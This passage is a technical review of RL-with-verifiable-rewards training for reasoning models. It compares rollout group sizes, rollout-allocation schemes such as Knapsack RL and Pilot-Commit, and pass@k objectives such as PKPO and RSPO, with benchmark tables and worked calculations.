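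A larger batch speeds up generation, but it saves time only if the model does not need many more rollouts to reach the same accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model until it reached 77% on two years of AIME problems. With eight rollouts per prompt, increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 prompts cut the time from 11.9 to 8.4 hours, and both runs used about 123,000 rollouts. With 2,048 prompts, training needed 60% more rollouts and took 14.7 hours.

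### Whether the group size caused the gains

The two continuations in *BroRL* differ in batch size and learning rate as well as N. Each step in the N = 16 run used 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 in total. Each step in the N = 512 run used 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts, or 65,536 in total, which is eight times as many. The researchers raised the learning rate for the larger run in proportion to the square root of the batch size, to about 2.8 times as high. They kept the number of parameter updates per step the same, so each update averaged over eight times as many rollouts.

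A larger batch makes updates less noisy even without larger groups. A third run with the same higher learning rate and 16 rollouts for each of 4,096 prompts would have isolated the effect of group size, because its batch would also have had 65,536 rollouts per step. Without that run, it is unclear whether the stalled run needed larger groups, larger batches, a higher learning rate or some combination of these.

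Li and colleagues studied this question on a smaller scale by comparing groups of 8 and 16 rollouts while keeping the number of rollouts per update the same. At two batch sizes, the learning curves were close when plotted against the number of rollouts used for training. This suggests that the total number of rollouts in the batch matters more than how the trainer divides them among prompts. However, groups of 8 and 16 are too similar in size to show what happens at 512.

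In the same study, the researchers doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts. The model reached its target with the same number of rollouts when they adjusted the learning rate, but needed 67% more when they left it unchanged. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* also reports that larger batches improved pass@1, and attributes this partly to less noise in the updates.

Dynamic sampling also kept 62% of the rollouts at N = 512 but only 41% at N = 16. The N = 16 run had trained on 535 × 8,192 ≈ 4.4 million rollouts after 535 steps, and the N = 512 run had trained on 107 × 65,536 ≈ 7.0 million after 107 steps. By these points, the two runs had generated similar numbers of rollouts, but the N = 512 run had trained on 60% more.

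This extra data is a benefit of large groups. Li and colleagues identify it as the mechanism specific to this method, separate from any claim that each rollout teaches the model more. But extra data alone does not easily explain the result, because the N = 16 run gained nothing in mathematics after step 225, although it trained on about 2.5 million more rollouts.

Comparing the runs by the number of groups they trained on favours large groups more strongly. By step 107, the N = 512 run had trained on 128 × 107 ≈ 13,700 groups, while the N = 16 run had trained on about 274,000 by step 535. The N = 512 run improved more despite visiting problems one-twentieth as often, so training on fewer, larger groups was at least no worse than training on many small ones.

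The paper tested no group size between 16 and 512, which the researchers name as its main limitation. The results therefore cannot show whether 64 or 128 rollouts would have achieved most of the gain, or when larger groups stop being worthwhile. Training with large groups can also make a model worse under some recipes. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone (2026)* reports that a seven-billion-parameter model's pass@1 fell from 22.5% to 16% during GRPO training at N = 64.

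### Where the math gain came from

With N = 512, the math average rose by 1.34 points between the starting checkpoint and step 191. Nearly all of the increase came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

| Benchmark | Start | N = 16, 535 more steps | N = 512, 191 more steps | N = 512, 419 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 49.58 | 54.38 | 57.50 | 60.42 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.04 | 35.83 | 36.88 | 35.63 |
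| AMC | 82.53 | 80.42 | 81.02 | 83.06 |
| MATH | 92.49 | 92.15 | 92.14 | 92.20 |
| Minerva | 49.03 | 48.55 | 49.08 | 48.58 |
| OlympiadBench | 60.44 | 60.77 | 61.54 | 62.11 |
| Average | 61.69 | 62.02 | 63.03 | 63.66 |

AIME 2024 rose by 7.92 points, from 238 to 276 correct answers out of 480 (16 attempts at each of 30 problems). Since the average weights all six benchmarks equally, this accounts for 1.32 points of its 1.34-point gain. Gains and losses on the other five almost cancel. At step 419, AIME 2024 still accounts for 1.81 points of the 1.97-point gain, and AIME 2025 is slightly below its starting value.

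The starting score may also have been unusually low. *BroRL* reports 49.58 on AIME 2024 for the starting checkpoint. The same checkpoint's scores were 51.87 and 51.93 in two other evaluations, which drew 32 and 64 samples per problem. Those evaluations used somewhat different settings, which may explain part of the difference. Even with a starting score near 52, the gain would be more than five points.

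The run with small groups also improved on AIME 2024, by 4.80 points after 535 steps, but its scores fell on most other benchmarks. After 191 steps, the model trained with large groups scored 1.01 points higher on average than the small-group run. About half of this difference came from AIME 2024, and most of the rest came from AIME 2025, OlympiadBench, AMC and Minerva. The large-group model's advantage over the small-group run is therefore spread across more benchmarks than its gain over the starting checkpoint.

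The coding results are more even. All four benchmarks improved by 1.6 to 3.1 points after 191 steps with large groups, compared with 0.1 to 1.2 points after 535 steps with small ones. NVIDIA's later model description lists much lower scores for the same benchmarks, which suggests they were scored differently. Under the later scoring, the four scores rose by an average of 3.9 points after 419 steps, compared with 4.6 points under the original scoring. The coding gain therefore does not depend on one small benchmark or one scoring method.

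The researchers also pooled more than 10,000 test problems and compared the two runs after about 140 hours each. Pass@1 was 0.33 percentage points higher for the model trained with large groups. A paired t-test gave t = 4.84 and a one-sided p-value of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation across test problems. They attribute the small difference to the strength of the starting model and the short additional training.

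This difference is smaller than the differences between the benchmark averages, partly because the pooled test counts every problem equally. AIME 2024 makes up one-sixth of the math average but at most 0.3% of the pooled problems. The test also compares only two trained models, so it can't measure how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated each training run with different random samples.

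### Other ways past the plateau

NVIDIA attributes the stall at 3,000 steps to too little exploration, which it says more rollouts can overcome. But *Nemotron Research Reasoning Qwen 1.5B v2 RLVE* reports that further training of the same checkpoint with a different method, RLVE, raised its score from 51.9% to 56.5% on AIME 2024 and from 34.0% to 39.8% on AIME 2025. Training with large groups had brought no lasting gain on AIME 2025. The stall was therefore at least partly due to the original recipe or the problems it used.

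Training with small groups doesn't always plateau either. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) started from the same DeepSeek model and used N = 8, 256 prompts per step, fixed settings and no dynamic sampling. The training reward rose over 4,380 steps without an extended plateau. The final model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for NVIDIA's 3,000-step checkpoint in the same evaluation.

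The *JustRL* model scored 52.6% on AIME 2024, below the *BroRL* model's 57.5%, but on AIME 2025 it scored 38.8%, above the *BroRL* model's 36.9%. Its larger lead on OlympiadBench, 68.0% to 61.5%, mostly reflects different evaluations, since the same 3,000-step checkpoint scored 67.8% in He and colleagues' tests and 60.4% in NVIDIA's.

He and colleagues estimate that their training used about 140 billion tokens. They estimate 680 billion, or 4.9 times as many, for the full training sequence that ended with 191 steps at N = 512. The large-group stage accounts for about 400 billion of those. They assume that every rollout reached the maximum length and that dynamic sampling discarded half of them, so the actual totals were probably lower. The comparison covers complete training histories, so it does not isolate the effect of a larger N on token use.

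### What pass@1 leaves open

All the scores in the October 2025 paper are pass@1, so the experiment does not test whether large groups widen coverage. The gain of 38 correct answers on AIME 2024 might come from two or three problems the model had never solved, or from more consistent answers to problems it already solved sometimes. Distinguishing the two would require per-problem results from both the starting checkpoint and the trained model, with many more than 16 samples per problem.

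## How many rollouts per problem a fixed budget should buy

*BroRL* compared groups of 16 and 512 and nothing in between, so it leaves open which group size makes the best use of a given budget. Generating rollouts is usually the main cost of training, so researchers often count the budget, C, in rollouts:

C = prompts per step × N × number of steps

With C fixed, a trainer can raise N only by using fewer prompts per step or taking fewer steps. The table shows the case of taking fewer steps, for a budget of one million rollouts with 32 prompts per step and 6,000 training problems.

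| N | Steps | Passes through the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,906 | 20.8 |
| 64 | 488 | 2.6 |
| 512 | 61 | 0.33 |

At N = 512, the budget runs out when the model has attempted only a third of the problems.

### The IsoCompute experiments

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured this trade-off in experiments that used about 120,000 NVIDIA H200 GPU-hours. They varied N from 8 to 2,048 and the number of prompts per step from 32 to 1,024. Most results come from GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. They also used two other models, with four and eight billion parameters, to check whether the pattern generalized.

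The researchers sorted mathematics problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them in 16 attempts. The Easy set has 6,000 problems with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.6. The Hard set has 5,000 problems with a rate between 0 and 0.0625, or at most one success in 16. They held out 300 similar problems per set for validation. The Hard set includes problems the model solves fairly often as well as some it may never solve, because a problem with a true success rate of 5% has an 81% chance of qualifying.

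The training settings also differed between the sets. On the Easy set, the researchers added a bonus for varied token choices and a penalty for drifting from the base model. They left out both on the Hard set because they made training unstable. They did not use dynamic sampling on either set, so a group in which every rollout failed still took up a place in the batch.

A larger N also means a larger batch, which needs a different learning rate. Cheng and colleagues found that a rate of 10⁻⁶ worked well for batches of 1,024 rollouts, then tried three ways of adapting it to batches of 8,192. Keeping the rate unchanged made learning slow, and raising it eightfold made training unstable. Multiplying it by the square root of eight (about 2.8) worked best, so they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size in all the main runs, as *BroRL* had done.

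Each run produced a curve of validation accuracy against rollouts used, with accuracy averaged over four attempts per problem. From each curve, the researchers kept only the points where accuracy reached a new high and fitted a sigmoid, a rising S-shaped curve, to them. They then compared the fitted curves for all group sizes. The highest curve at a given budget shows the best accuracy achievable with that budget, and its group size is the best N.

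Keeping only new highs slightly overstates every run's performance, because some highs are due to chance. Sampling alone gives an evaluation with 1,200 answers a standard error of up to 1.4 percentage points. The fitted curves smooth out part of this noise, but the rest could still change the ranking of neighbouring group sizes.

### The best group size rises with the budget, then levels off

Small groups improved quickly and then stalled, while large groups started more slowly but kept improving for longer, so the best N rose with the budget on both sets. The best N levelled off at 512 on the Easy set with 32 prompts per step, where groups of 2,048 brought no further gain, and at a smaller size on the Hard set.

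The pattern fits the earlier comparison of groups of 4 to 32 rollouts. It also fits the result in *BroRL*, where large groups helped a model that had already trained for 3,000 steps.

Several checks support the general trend, though not a single best N for every case. Measuring the budget in tokens instead of rollouts gave nearly the same curve. For the two other models, groups larger than eight also did best at high budgets, but the best size depended on the model and the problems. Larger groups also raised scores on AIME 2024, which was not in the training or validation data. The trend was similar with PPO and with CISPO, which limits the size of updates differently from GRPO.

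Cheng and colleagues expected the best N to level off because the set of training problems is fixed. More rollouts per problem make the update more precise but don't add new problems. To test this, the researchers cut the Easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, which meant the model passed through it 12 times as often for the same number of rollouts at a given N. The best N then levelled off at 256, and at N = 512 validation accuracy fell as the model overfitted.

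The number of prompts per step mattered less than N, especially on the Easy set, where validation accuracy varied by 9.2% across values of N and by 1.9% across numbers of prompts. On the Hard set the ranges were 3.1% and 2.2%, so the choice of N matters less there and its effect is harder to measure.

When hardware limits the number of rollouts in a batch, trainers must choose between more prompts and more rollouts per prompt. On the Easy set, more prompts worked better in short runs, while more rollouts per prompt worked better in long ones. The Hard set showed no such steady trend. More prompts sometimes helped in runs of intermediate length, which the researchers attribute to the model overfitting to the few problems it had any success on.

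When the trainer can choose all three quantities, Cheng and colleagues recommend first setting N from the fitted curve, then using the fewest prompts per step that keep training stable, and spending the rest of the budget on more steps.

### Why 512 rollouts did worse on the Hard set

On the Hard set, runs with N = 512 ended with lower average accuracy than runs with smaller groups. This is surprising because the main argument for large groups is that they find rare successes, which should matter most on hard problems.

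Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use many rollouts on problems the model can't learn from, while small groups allow more frequent updates on the problems within reach. The second reason matters more. If 40% of the problems are out of reach, about 40% of the rollouts go to them whatever the group size, but group size does change how often the model can learn from the rest. Suppose a problem has p = 5% and receives 512 rollouts in total. One group of 512 gives the model a single update. With groups of 16, about 18 of the 32 visits would contain a success even if p never rose, and each of those updates can make the next success more likely.

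The experiment also tested N = 512 under unfavourable conditions. The researchers limited batches on the Hard set to 16,384 rollouts, so groups of 512 allowed only 32 prompts per step. *BroRL* used 128 prompts with the same group size and replaced the groups that gave no signal. The Hard set result therefore does not show that 512 rollouts per problem are too many in a larger batch.

Average accuracy can also hide a gain in coverage, so Cheng and colleagues computed two other scores. Best@4 is another name for pass@4. Worst@4 is the share of problems for which all four answers are correct, so its expected value for a problem with success probability p is p⁴.

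In the earlier example, model A solves one problem 90% of the time and another never, while model B solves each 25% of the time. A has a best@4 of 50% and a worst@4 of 33%, compared with 68% and 0.4% for B. Sharpening raises worst@4 most, while spreading success over more problems raises best@4.

At the largest budget, the best group size N was different for worst@4 and best@4. On the Easy set, worst@4 peaked at a larger N than best@4. The base model already solved these problems in a third to a half of its attempts, so a small group was enough to find a correct answer, and larger groups mainly made the answers more reliable. On the Hard set, best@4 peaked at the larger N, and this pattern was even clearer on problems the base model had failed 128 times in a row.

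The training problems showed the same split. With the same total number of rollouts, N = 128 left fewer Hard problems at zero accuracy than N = 8, but N = 8 raised accuracy further on a subset of problems. The best N for a fixed budget therefore depends on whether the goal is to get the best single answer or to solve as many problems as possible at least once.

However, best@4 is only a rough measure of coverage. A problem the model solves in 1% of attempts contributes 0.04 to the expected score, and one it solves in 20% of attempts contributes 0.59. Improving from 1% to 20% would therefore raise best@4 by a large amount, even though the model could already solve the problem. The result shows that large groups spread success more widely at small sample budgets, but not that the model solved anything the base model would have failed to solve in hundreds of attempts.

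### Bandit theory recommends more steps

A simple mathematical model suggests that a trainer should keep N small and take as many steps as possible. Cheng and colleagues consider training on a single problem and treat it as a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible answer is one machine, and the policy has a separate score for each answer. Extending an earlier proof, they find that after t updates with N samples each, the expected shortfall from the best possible performance is at most of the order of

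A / (N × t) + B / t

A depends on how noisy the updates are, and B is a much smaller constant that does not depend on the noise. N × t is the total number of rollouts, so how the trainer divides a fixed budget does not change the first term. The second term depends only on the number of steps, so more steps with small groups should always be at least as good as fewer steps with large ones.

For example, suppose A is 100 times B and the budget is 10,240 rollouts. With N = 8, the budget covers 1,280 steps and the bound is 0.0105 × B. With N = 512, it covers 20 steps and the bound is 0.0598 × B, nearly six times as high.

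The experiments contradict this prediction at high budgets. The researchers attribute this to prompt interference, which cannot occur with a single problem. They argue that more rollouts per prompt reduce the harm from interference by spreading improvement more evenly across problems (a later section covers the formal theory).

The model's accuracy on individual training problems gives some support to this account. Every problem in the Easy set started with a success rate of at least 0.3. After training with N = 8, many were near 100%, but others had fallen close to zero, so the model had become worse at some problems it could already solve. Success rates were less polarised after training with N = 128 and the same total number of rollouts.

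It is less clear that training on other problems caused the loss. The mass-balance theorem in *BroRL* shows that an update from a small group of rollouts can lower the total probability of correct answers on the same problem the rollouts came from. Training on each declining problem alone would show which of the two caused the loss.

GRPO's advantage formula may be another reason the theory fails. The bandit analysis assumes that N changes only the noise in an update, not its average direction. That is true of the simplest policy-gradient methods, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives hard prompts more weight as N grows. This could help large groups cover more of the Hard set. It cannot be the whole explanation, because larger groups also did better on the Hard set with PPO, which does not use this division.

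A more accurate group mean does not seem to be the reason either. In a separate test with 128 prompts per step, Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary runs at N = 64 and N = 256 with a run that computed advantages from 256 rollouts but trained on only a random 64 of them. That run did about as well as the N = 64 run, and the full N = 256 run did best.

The researchers conclude that large groups help mainly through broader exploration. But the full run also averaged each update over four times as many rollouts, which makes the update less noisy. And when a group of 256 contained only one correct answer, the random selection discarded it three times out of four. The test rules out the precision of the mean as the main benefit, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from finding rare answers and how much from the larger batch.

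### Rules that favour medium difficulty

All these runs gave every prompt the same number of rollouts. A trainer could instead move rollouts from problems that need few to problems that need many. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the waste from equal allocation. With eight rollouts per prompt, less than 60% of the rollouts contributed to an update at any time in training, and by step 1,000 the share had fallen to about 20%. Fixing this by raising N for every prompt would take a lot of compute, because rare successes can take hundreds of rollouts to find.

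Any rule for dividing the rollouts needs an estimate of each prompt's difficulty. Pilot-Commit (Kim, Yang et al., 2026, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*) estimates this from a first round of rollouts. At N = 64, the trainer draws 16 pilot rollouts for each of 384 prompts. Prompts with a pilot success rate between 0.125 and 0.75 qualify for another 48 rollouts, and 128 of these prompts form the training batch. The trainer defers harder prompts to the next pass through the data and permanently removes any prompt whose 16 pilot rollouts are all correct.

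The researchers chose this range because GRPO's update is largest when half the rollouts are correct. They set the lower limit closer to zero than the upper limit is to one because success rates on hard problems tend to move towards the middle as the model improves.

They measured the saving as the number of rollouts needed to reach a common accuracy target, usually the highest accuracy that ordinary GRPO achieved.

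| Model size | N | GRPO, million rollouts | Pilot-Commit, million rollouts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 15.97 | 10.57 | 1.5 |
| 4 billion | 64 | 2.50 | 1.66 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 64 | 1.56 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 4.10 | 2.15 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 16 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.0 |
| 4 billion | 16 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 8 billion | 16 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| 14 billion | 16 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.0 |

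Pilot-Commit saves less at N = 16 because the pilot round already uses half of each group. DAPO generates full groups for three times as many prompts as it needs. In the cases where DAPO reached the target, Pilot-Commit used 2.3 to 4.0 times fewer rollouts.

The saving in time can be larger than the saving in rollouts. For the 14-billion-parameter model at N = 64, a Pilot-Commit step took 299 seconds, compared with 248 for a GRPO step. But Pilot-Commit reached the target in about 175 steps instead of 500, so at these speeds it needed 14.5 hours instead of 34.5.

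These savings come partly from dropping prompts that the model rarely solves. To meet the lower limit of 0.125, a prompt needs at least one success in 8 pilot rollouts, two in 16, or four in 32. The table gives the chance that a prompt meets this limit.

| Success probability (p) | 8 pilot rollouts | 16 pilot rollouts | 32 pilot rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 34% | 19% | 7.4% |
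| 25% | 90% | 94% | 97% |

A larger pilot round makes the filter stricter on problems with rare successes, because it estimates their low success rates more accurately. If 16 pilot rollouts on a problem with p = 1% include a correct answer, there is a more than 90% chance that they include only one. In that case, the trainer sets the prompt aside and does not train on that answer.

Kim and colleagues tested other lower limits and found that 0.125 gave slightly better accuracy than no limit. They judged the result by average accuracy, which is a poor measure of success on rare answers. Removing solved problems may also have a downside. When they trained with ordinary GRPO for three passes, 81.2% of the problems the model solved on every attempt in the second pass were still solved on every attempt in the third. Pilot-Commit would have removed all of these problems after the second pass, including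 the other 18.8%, so the model would have had no chance to relearn any it had lost.

*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) spreads one budget over the whole run, so rollouts saved in one pass can be used in a later one. Its method, CERO, keeps a running estimate of each problem's success probability p and scores the problem by the expected value of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%. It then compares the value of further rollouts on each problem with a threshold that rises when the run is using its budget too fast. Problems above the threshold get the maximum number of rollouts, and the rest get none in that pass.

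The experiments used an average of eight rollouts per prompt and a maximum of 16. Zong and colleagues report higher accuracy rather than a saving in rollouts. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, accuracy was 1.5 to 6.0 points higher than with GRPO, depending on the model.

CERO lowers the priority of rarely solved problems more gradually than Pilot-Commit does. A new problem starts with a priority score of 0.167. After 16 rollouts, the score is 0.237 if eight were correct, 0.094 if one was correct and 0.050 if none were. Even if CERO selects a rarely solved problem, though, 16 rollouts are unlikely to find a very rare answer.

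*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which predicts success rates from recent rollouts and then divides the budget to minimise the expected noise in the update. This method is also designed to make the update as a whole more reliable, rather than to find a first success.

### Leftover rollouts for unsolved problems

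*Knapsack RL* takes its name from the classic problem of packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Here the items are groups of rollouts, and the value of giving N rollouts to a problem is

[1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N] × p(1 − p)²

The first factor is the chance that the group contains both correct and wrong answers. The second approximates how much one update would raise p and is largest at p = 1/3. The trainer estimates p from the previous pass through the data, then divides the budget to maximize total value, within limits such as a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 128 rollouts per problem.

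The formula assigns many rollouts to moderately hard problems but few to very hard ones. Suppose a rollout is worth running only if it adds at least 0.0001 to the total value. A problem with p = 1/3 then gets 16 rollouts and one with p = 5% gets 61, but one with p = 1% gets only the minimum of two. When p is small, the value of an extra rollout is roughly p², because the chance of a success and, by the formula, the usefulness of that success are both roughly proportional to p.

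The formula gives a value of zero for a problem with no recorded success, so Li, Chen and colleagues added an exception. They first estimate how many rollouts the other problems need, then divide the remainder among the unsolved ones. The remainder is larger late in training, when many problems have become easy, so unsolved problems can receive far more rollouts than under equal allocation. With an average of eight rollouts per prompt, some prompts received up to 93.

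In one test, *Knapsack RL* matched equal groups with about half the rollouts. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with it on 1,024 rollouts per step averaged 45.5% on mathematics and science benchmarks, while equal groups reached 39.8% with the same budget and 45.2% with twice as many rollouts. Across four models, *Knapsack RL* reports average gains of about two to four points at equal budgets, and the version that appeared at ICML 2026 gives the same range.

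The effect on the hardest problems was smaller. Of 17,917 training problems, 3,793 still had a success rate of zero after training with equal groups, compared with 3,596 after *Knapsack RL*, a reduction of 5%. The model had solved at least 577 of those 3,596 at some point during training, so finding a correct answer once was not enough to make it reliable on a problem.

### Allocating rollouts to find a first success

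*Where to Spend Rollouts* uses the discovery formula to argue against equal groups and proposes HORA, a method that prioritizes prompts without a success. Each prompt first gets eight rollouts. The trainer then assigns the remaining rollouts one at a time, each to the prompt where it would most increase the estimated chance of a correct answer among that prompt's extra rollouts.

The estimate treats every success probability as equally likely before the first eight rollouts. After eight failures, the next rollout therefore has an estimated 10% chance of being correct. If the trainer used the observed rate of zero instead, it would never try the prompt again.

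Suppose half the prompts in a batch have no successes in eight attempts, the other half have four, and the average budget is 32 rollouts per prompt. HORA gives 47 rollouts to each unsolved prompt and 17 to each half-solved one. A few extra rollouts are almost certain to find a correct answer to a half-solved prompt, so further ones add little. Pilot-Commit would instead stop sampling the unsolved prompts and give more rollouts to the half-solved ones.

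The researchers compared HORA with equal groups of 32, using the same total number of rollouts. HORA's pass@1 was similar for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models and higher on all four benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its largest gain at high k was 13.3 points in pass@1024 on AIME 2025, or four more of the 30 problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

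## Rewarding a set of answers for containing one success

Moving rollouts between problems does not change the reward, because each rollout still receives a 1 or 0 regardless of the others in its group. Several research teams have instead trained models directly on pass@k, which rewards a set of answers jointly.

### The pass@k gradient

For one problem, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training increases it by following its gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. By the chain rule,

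gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p

Pass@1 training follows the gradient of p. Training on pass@k multiplies this gradient by a prompt weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1), which depends on how often the model already solves the problem.

The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that k − 1 rollouts all fail. Only then does one more correct rollout change the set's result, because otherwise the set already contains a success. If k is 8 and the model solves a problem half the time, the other seven rollouts all fail in one of 128 sets on average, so the weight is 8/128, or about 0.06. The problem almost stops contributing to training because the model easily solves it within eight tries. At p = 1%, the weight is 7.5. The weight exceeds 1 when p is below about 26% for k = 8, or about 17% for k = 16.

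*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains the falling weight as an opportunity cost. Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability the model adds to an answer it already finds has to come from other answers.

Since the weight is never negative, pass@k and pass@1 training push the model in the same direction on any single problem, but by different amounts. Both objectives are highest at p = 1, and neither directly rewards variety. Variety helps when similar problems need different methods. Suppose a model cannot tell three problems apart, and method A solves only the first two while method B solves only the third. Always choosing A gives 67% on both measures, which is the best possible pass@1. Choosing A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise gives the best possible pass@2, 78%, but lowers pass@1 to 56%.

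### How PKPO assigns credit

The formula contains p, which the trainer does not know. Pass-at-k Policy Optimization (PKPO), the method that Walder and Karkhanis developed at Google DeepMind, estimates the gradient from the N rollouts in a group, c of them correct. It works as if the trainer did the following:

- List every possible set of k rollouts from the group.
- Give a set a reward of 1 if it contains at least one correct rollout, and 0 otherwise.
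- Credit each rollout with the total reward of the sets it belongs to, divided by the number of all sets.

The trainer doesn't need to list the sets, because counting them gives a short formula. A correct rollout receives k/N. A wrong rollout receives

(k/N) × ρ(N − 1, c, k − 1)

Here ρ(n, c, k) = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the standard pass@k estimate. In this case, it gives the chance that k − 1 rollouts drawn from the other N − 1 include at least one success.

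In a group of eight rollouts with one correct and k = 4, there are 70 sets of four, and each rollout belongs to 35 of them. All 35 sets that contain the correct rollout succeed, so its credit is 35/70 = 0.5. Each wrong rollout shares 15 of its 35 sets with the correct one, so its credit is 15/70 = 0.214. The formula gives the same credit for a wrong rollout, since ρ(7, 1, 3) = 1 − 20/35 = 0.429, and half of that is 0.214.

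Wrong rollouts get credit because the reward goes to the whole set, which may also contain a correct rollout. Each wrong rollout's credit rises with the number of correct rollouts in the group, from 0.357 with two to 0.486 with four. With five correct, only three are wrong, so every set of four contains a success and all eight rollouts, right or wrong, receive 0.5.

Walder and Karkhanis describe this credit as encouragement to explore, and they prove that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased. A rollout receives the credit because of what its companions did, whatever its own content, so the credit does not teach the model to be wrong. Over many groups, this part of the credit raises every possible answer in proportion to its probability, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they must still add up to 1.

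### Why the credits need a baseline

In a single group, the lift does not cancel, because the update raises the probability of only the eight answers the model sampled, including the seven wrong ones. This creates noise, which the trainer reduces by subtracting a baseline from each credit. In the PKPO experiments, training diverged even at k = 1 without a baseline equal to the average reward of the other rollouts.

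For larger k, subtracting the average credit of the other rollouts would bias the estimate, because their credits depend on whether this rollout is correct and a baseline must not. Walder and Karkhanis offer two solutions. One recomputes the other rollouts' credits using only sets that exclude this rollout. The other subtracts from each set's reward the reward it would have had without this rollout, so the rollout is credited only with what it added.

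The second solution had the lowest variance in a one-dimensional test problem, so the researchers used it to train language models. With 0/1 rewards, it gives wrong rollouts no credit at all, since a wrong answer never turns a failed set into a successful one. A correct rollout receives

(k/N) × C(N − c, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)

The fraction is the share of possible companion sets in which every rollout fails, and it directly estimates (1 − p)^(k−1). In the group of eight, the lone correct rollout still receives 0.5. If a second rollout were correct, each would receive 0.286, because some of its companion sets would already contain the other correct rollout.

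### Choosing k independently of the group size

PKPO also lets k differ from N. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), published at about the same time, uses a similar baseline but treats the whole group as one set. Walder and Karkhanis point out that this estimator is the special case k = N. A group of 16 can then only train pass@16, and a correct rollout gets credit only if it is the only success in the group, so a group with two or more successes provides no training signal.

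A trainer who wanted pass@8 could split the 16 rollouts into two sets of eight and treat each set separately. If the group contains two correct rollouts, they end up in different sets 53% of the time, and each receives a credit of 0.5. Otherwise they share a set and neither receives any credit. PKPO averages over all 12,870 possible sets of eight and gives each correct rollout 0.267. The expected credit is the same under both methods, but under PKPO the credit doesn't depend on a random split.

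When k is close to N, there are fewer sets to average over, so the estimate is noisier. Zhang and colleagues trained models with k = 4 and groups of N = 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts. Accuracy was lowest with groups of four and generally improved with group size, though larger groups also used more rollouts. They recommend setting N to at least 2k.

### Graded rewards

Some tasks have more than two outcomes. For example, a program may pass 60% of its tests. The corresponding objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among k rollouts. It equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1.

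PKPO estimates max@k by sorting the rollouts by reward and counting the sets of k in which each one has the highest reward. In a group of eight with k = 4, the best rollout is the highest in 35 of the 70 sets, the second best in 20, and the next three in 10, 4 and 1. The three lowest can never be the best of four. The estimate is the average of the rewards, weighted by these counts. For training, a rollout's credit depends on how much it raises the maximum of the sets that include it.

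Maximising the best of several results favours riskier policies. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one policy averages 6 and another averages 5, but the better of two attempts averages 6 for the first and 7.5 for the second. The second policy could achieve this by scoring 0 or 10 with equal probability. In an example from Walder and Karkhanis, a model draws numbers around an adjustable mean, and the reward rises as a number approaches 1 but drops to zero beyond it. The best mean is closer to 1 for larger k, because a few overshoots do no harm if one number lands just below 1.

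### The hitchhiking problem

The simplest way to train on pass@k is to treat k rollouts as one long answer and give each the set's reward. A wrong rollout then gets the full reward if it shares a set with a correct one, a flaw Zhang and colleagues call hitchhiking. Their method, Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization (RSPO), instead weights each rollout by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the probability that a rollout is correct, and estimates this weight from the other rollouts in the group.

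For 0/1 rewards, RSPO's weight is the same formula that PKPO uses in its language-model runs, though the two papers derive it differently. Without its baseline, PKPO's version still includes hitchhiking. Splitting the group of eight into two sets of four would give three of the seven wrong rollouts a credit of 0.5 each and the other four none. The average is 0.214, which is the credit PKPO gives every wrong rollout before the baseline. Averaging over all sets spreads the undeserved credit evenly, and only the baseline removes it.

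Hitchhiking therefore adds noise without changing the average direction of training, but the noise can hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with 16 rollouts per prompt and k set to 2, 4 and 8. The version with shared rewards got worse as k rose, and RSPO outperformed it on all five mathematics benchmarks. The finding also held for a seven-billion-parameter model. RSPO usually did best at pass@k when trained with the same k. The shared-reward version subtracted no baseline, which also adds noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hitchhiking.

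### Pass@k Training

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, started from GRPO-style advantages and developed three versions that change what the algorithm compares.

The first method splits the N rollouts into separate sets of k and compares the sets' rewards with one another, as GRPO does with individual rollouts. Every rollout in a set gets the set's advantage, so a wrong rollout can be reinforced because another in its set is correct. The second method draws random, overlapping sets from the same rollouts and gives each rollout the sum of the advantages of the sets it belongs to. With 32 rollouts, the second method worked better than the first and roughly matched the pass@k that the first reached with 128.

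The third version replaces the random draws with exact counts, as PKPO does. If m is the share of all possible sets that contain a success, the standard deviation of the sets' rewards is √(m(1 − m)), and a correct rollout's advantage is

(1 − m) / √(m(1 − m))

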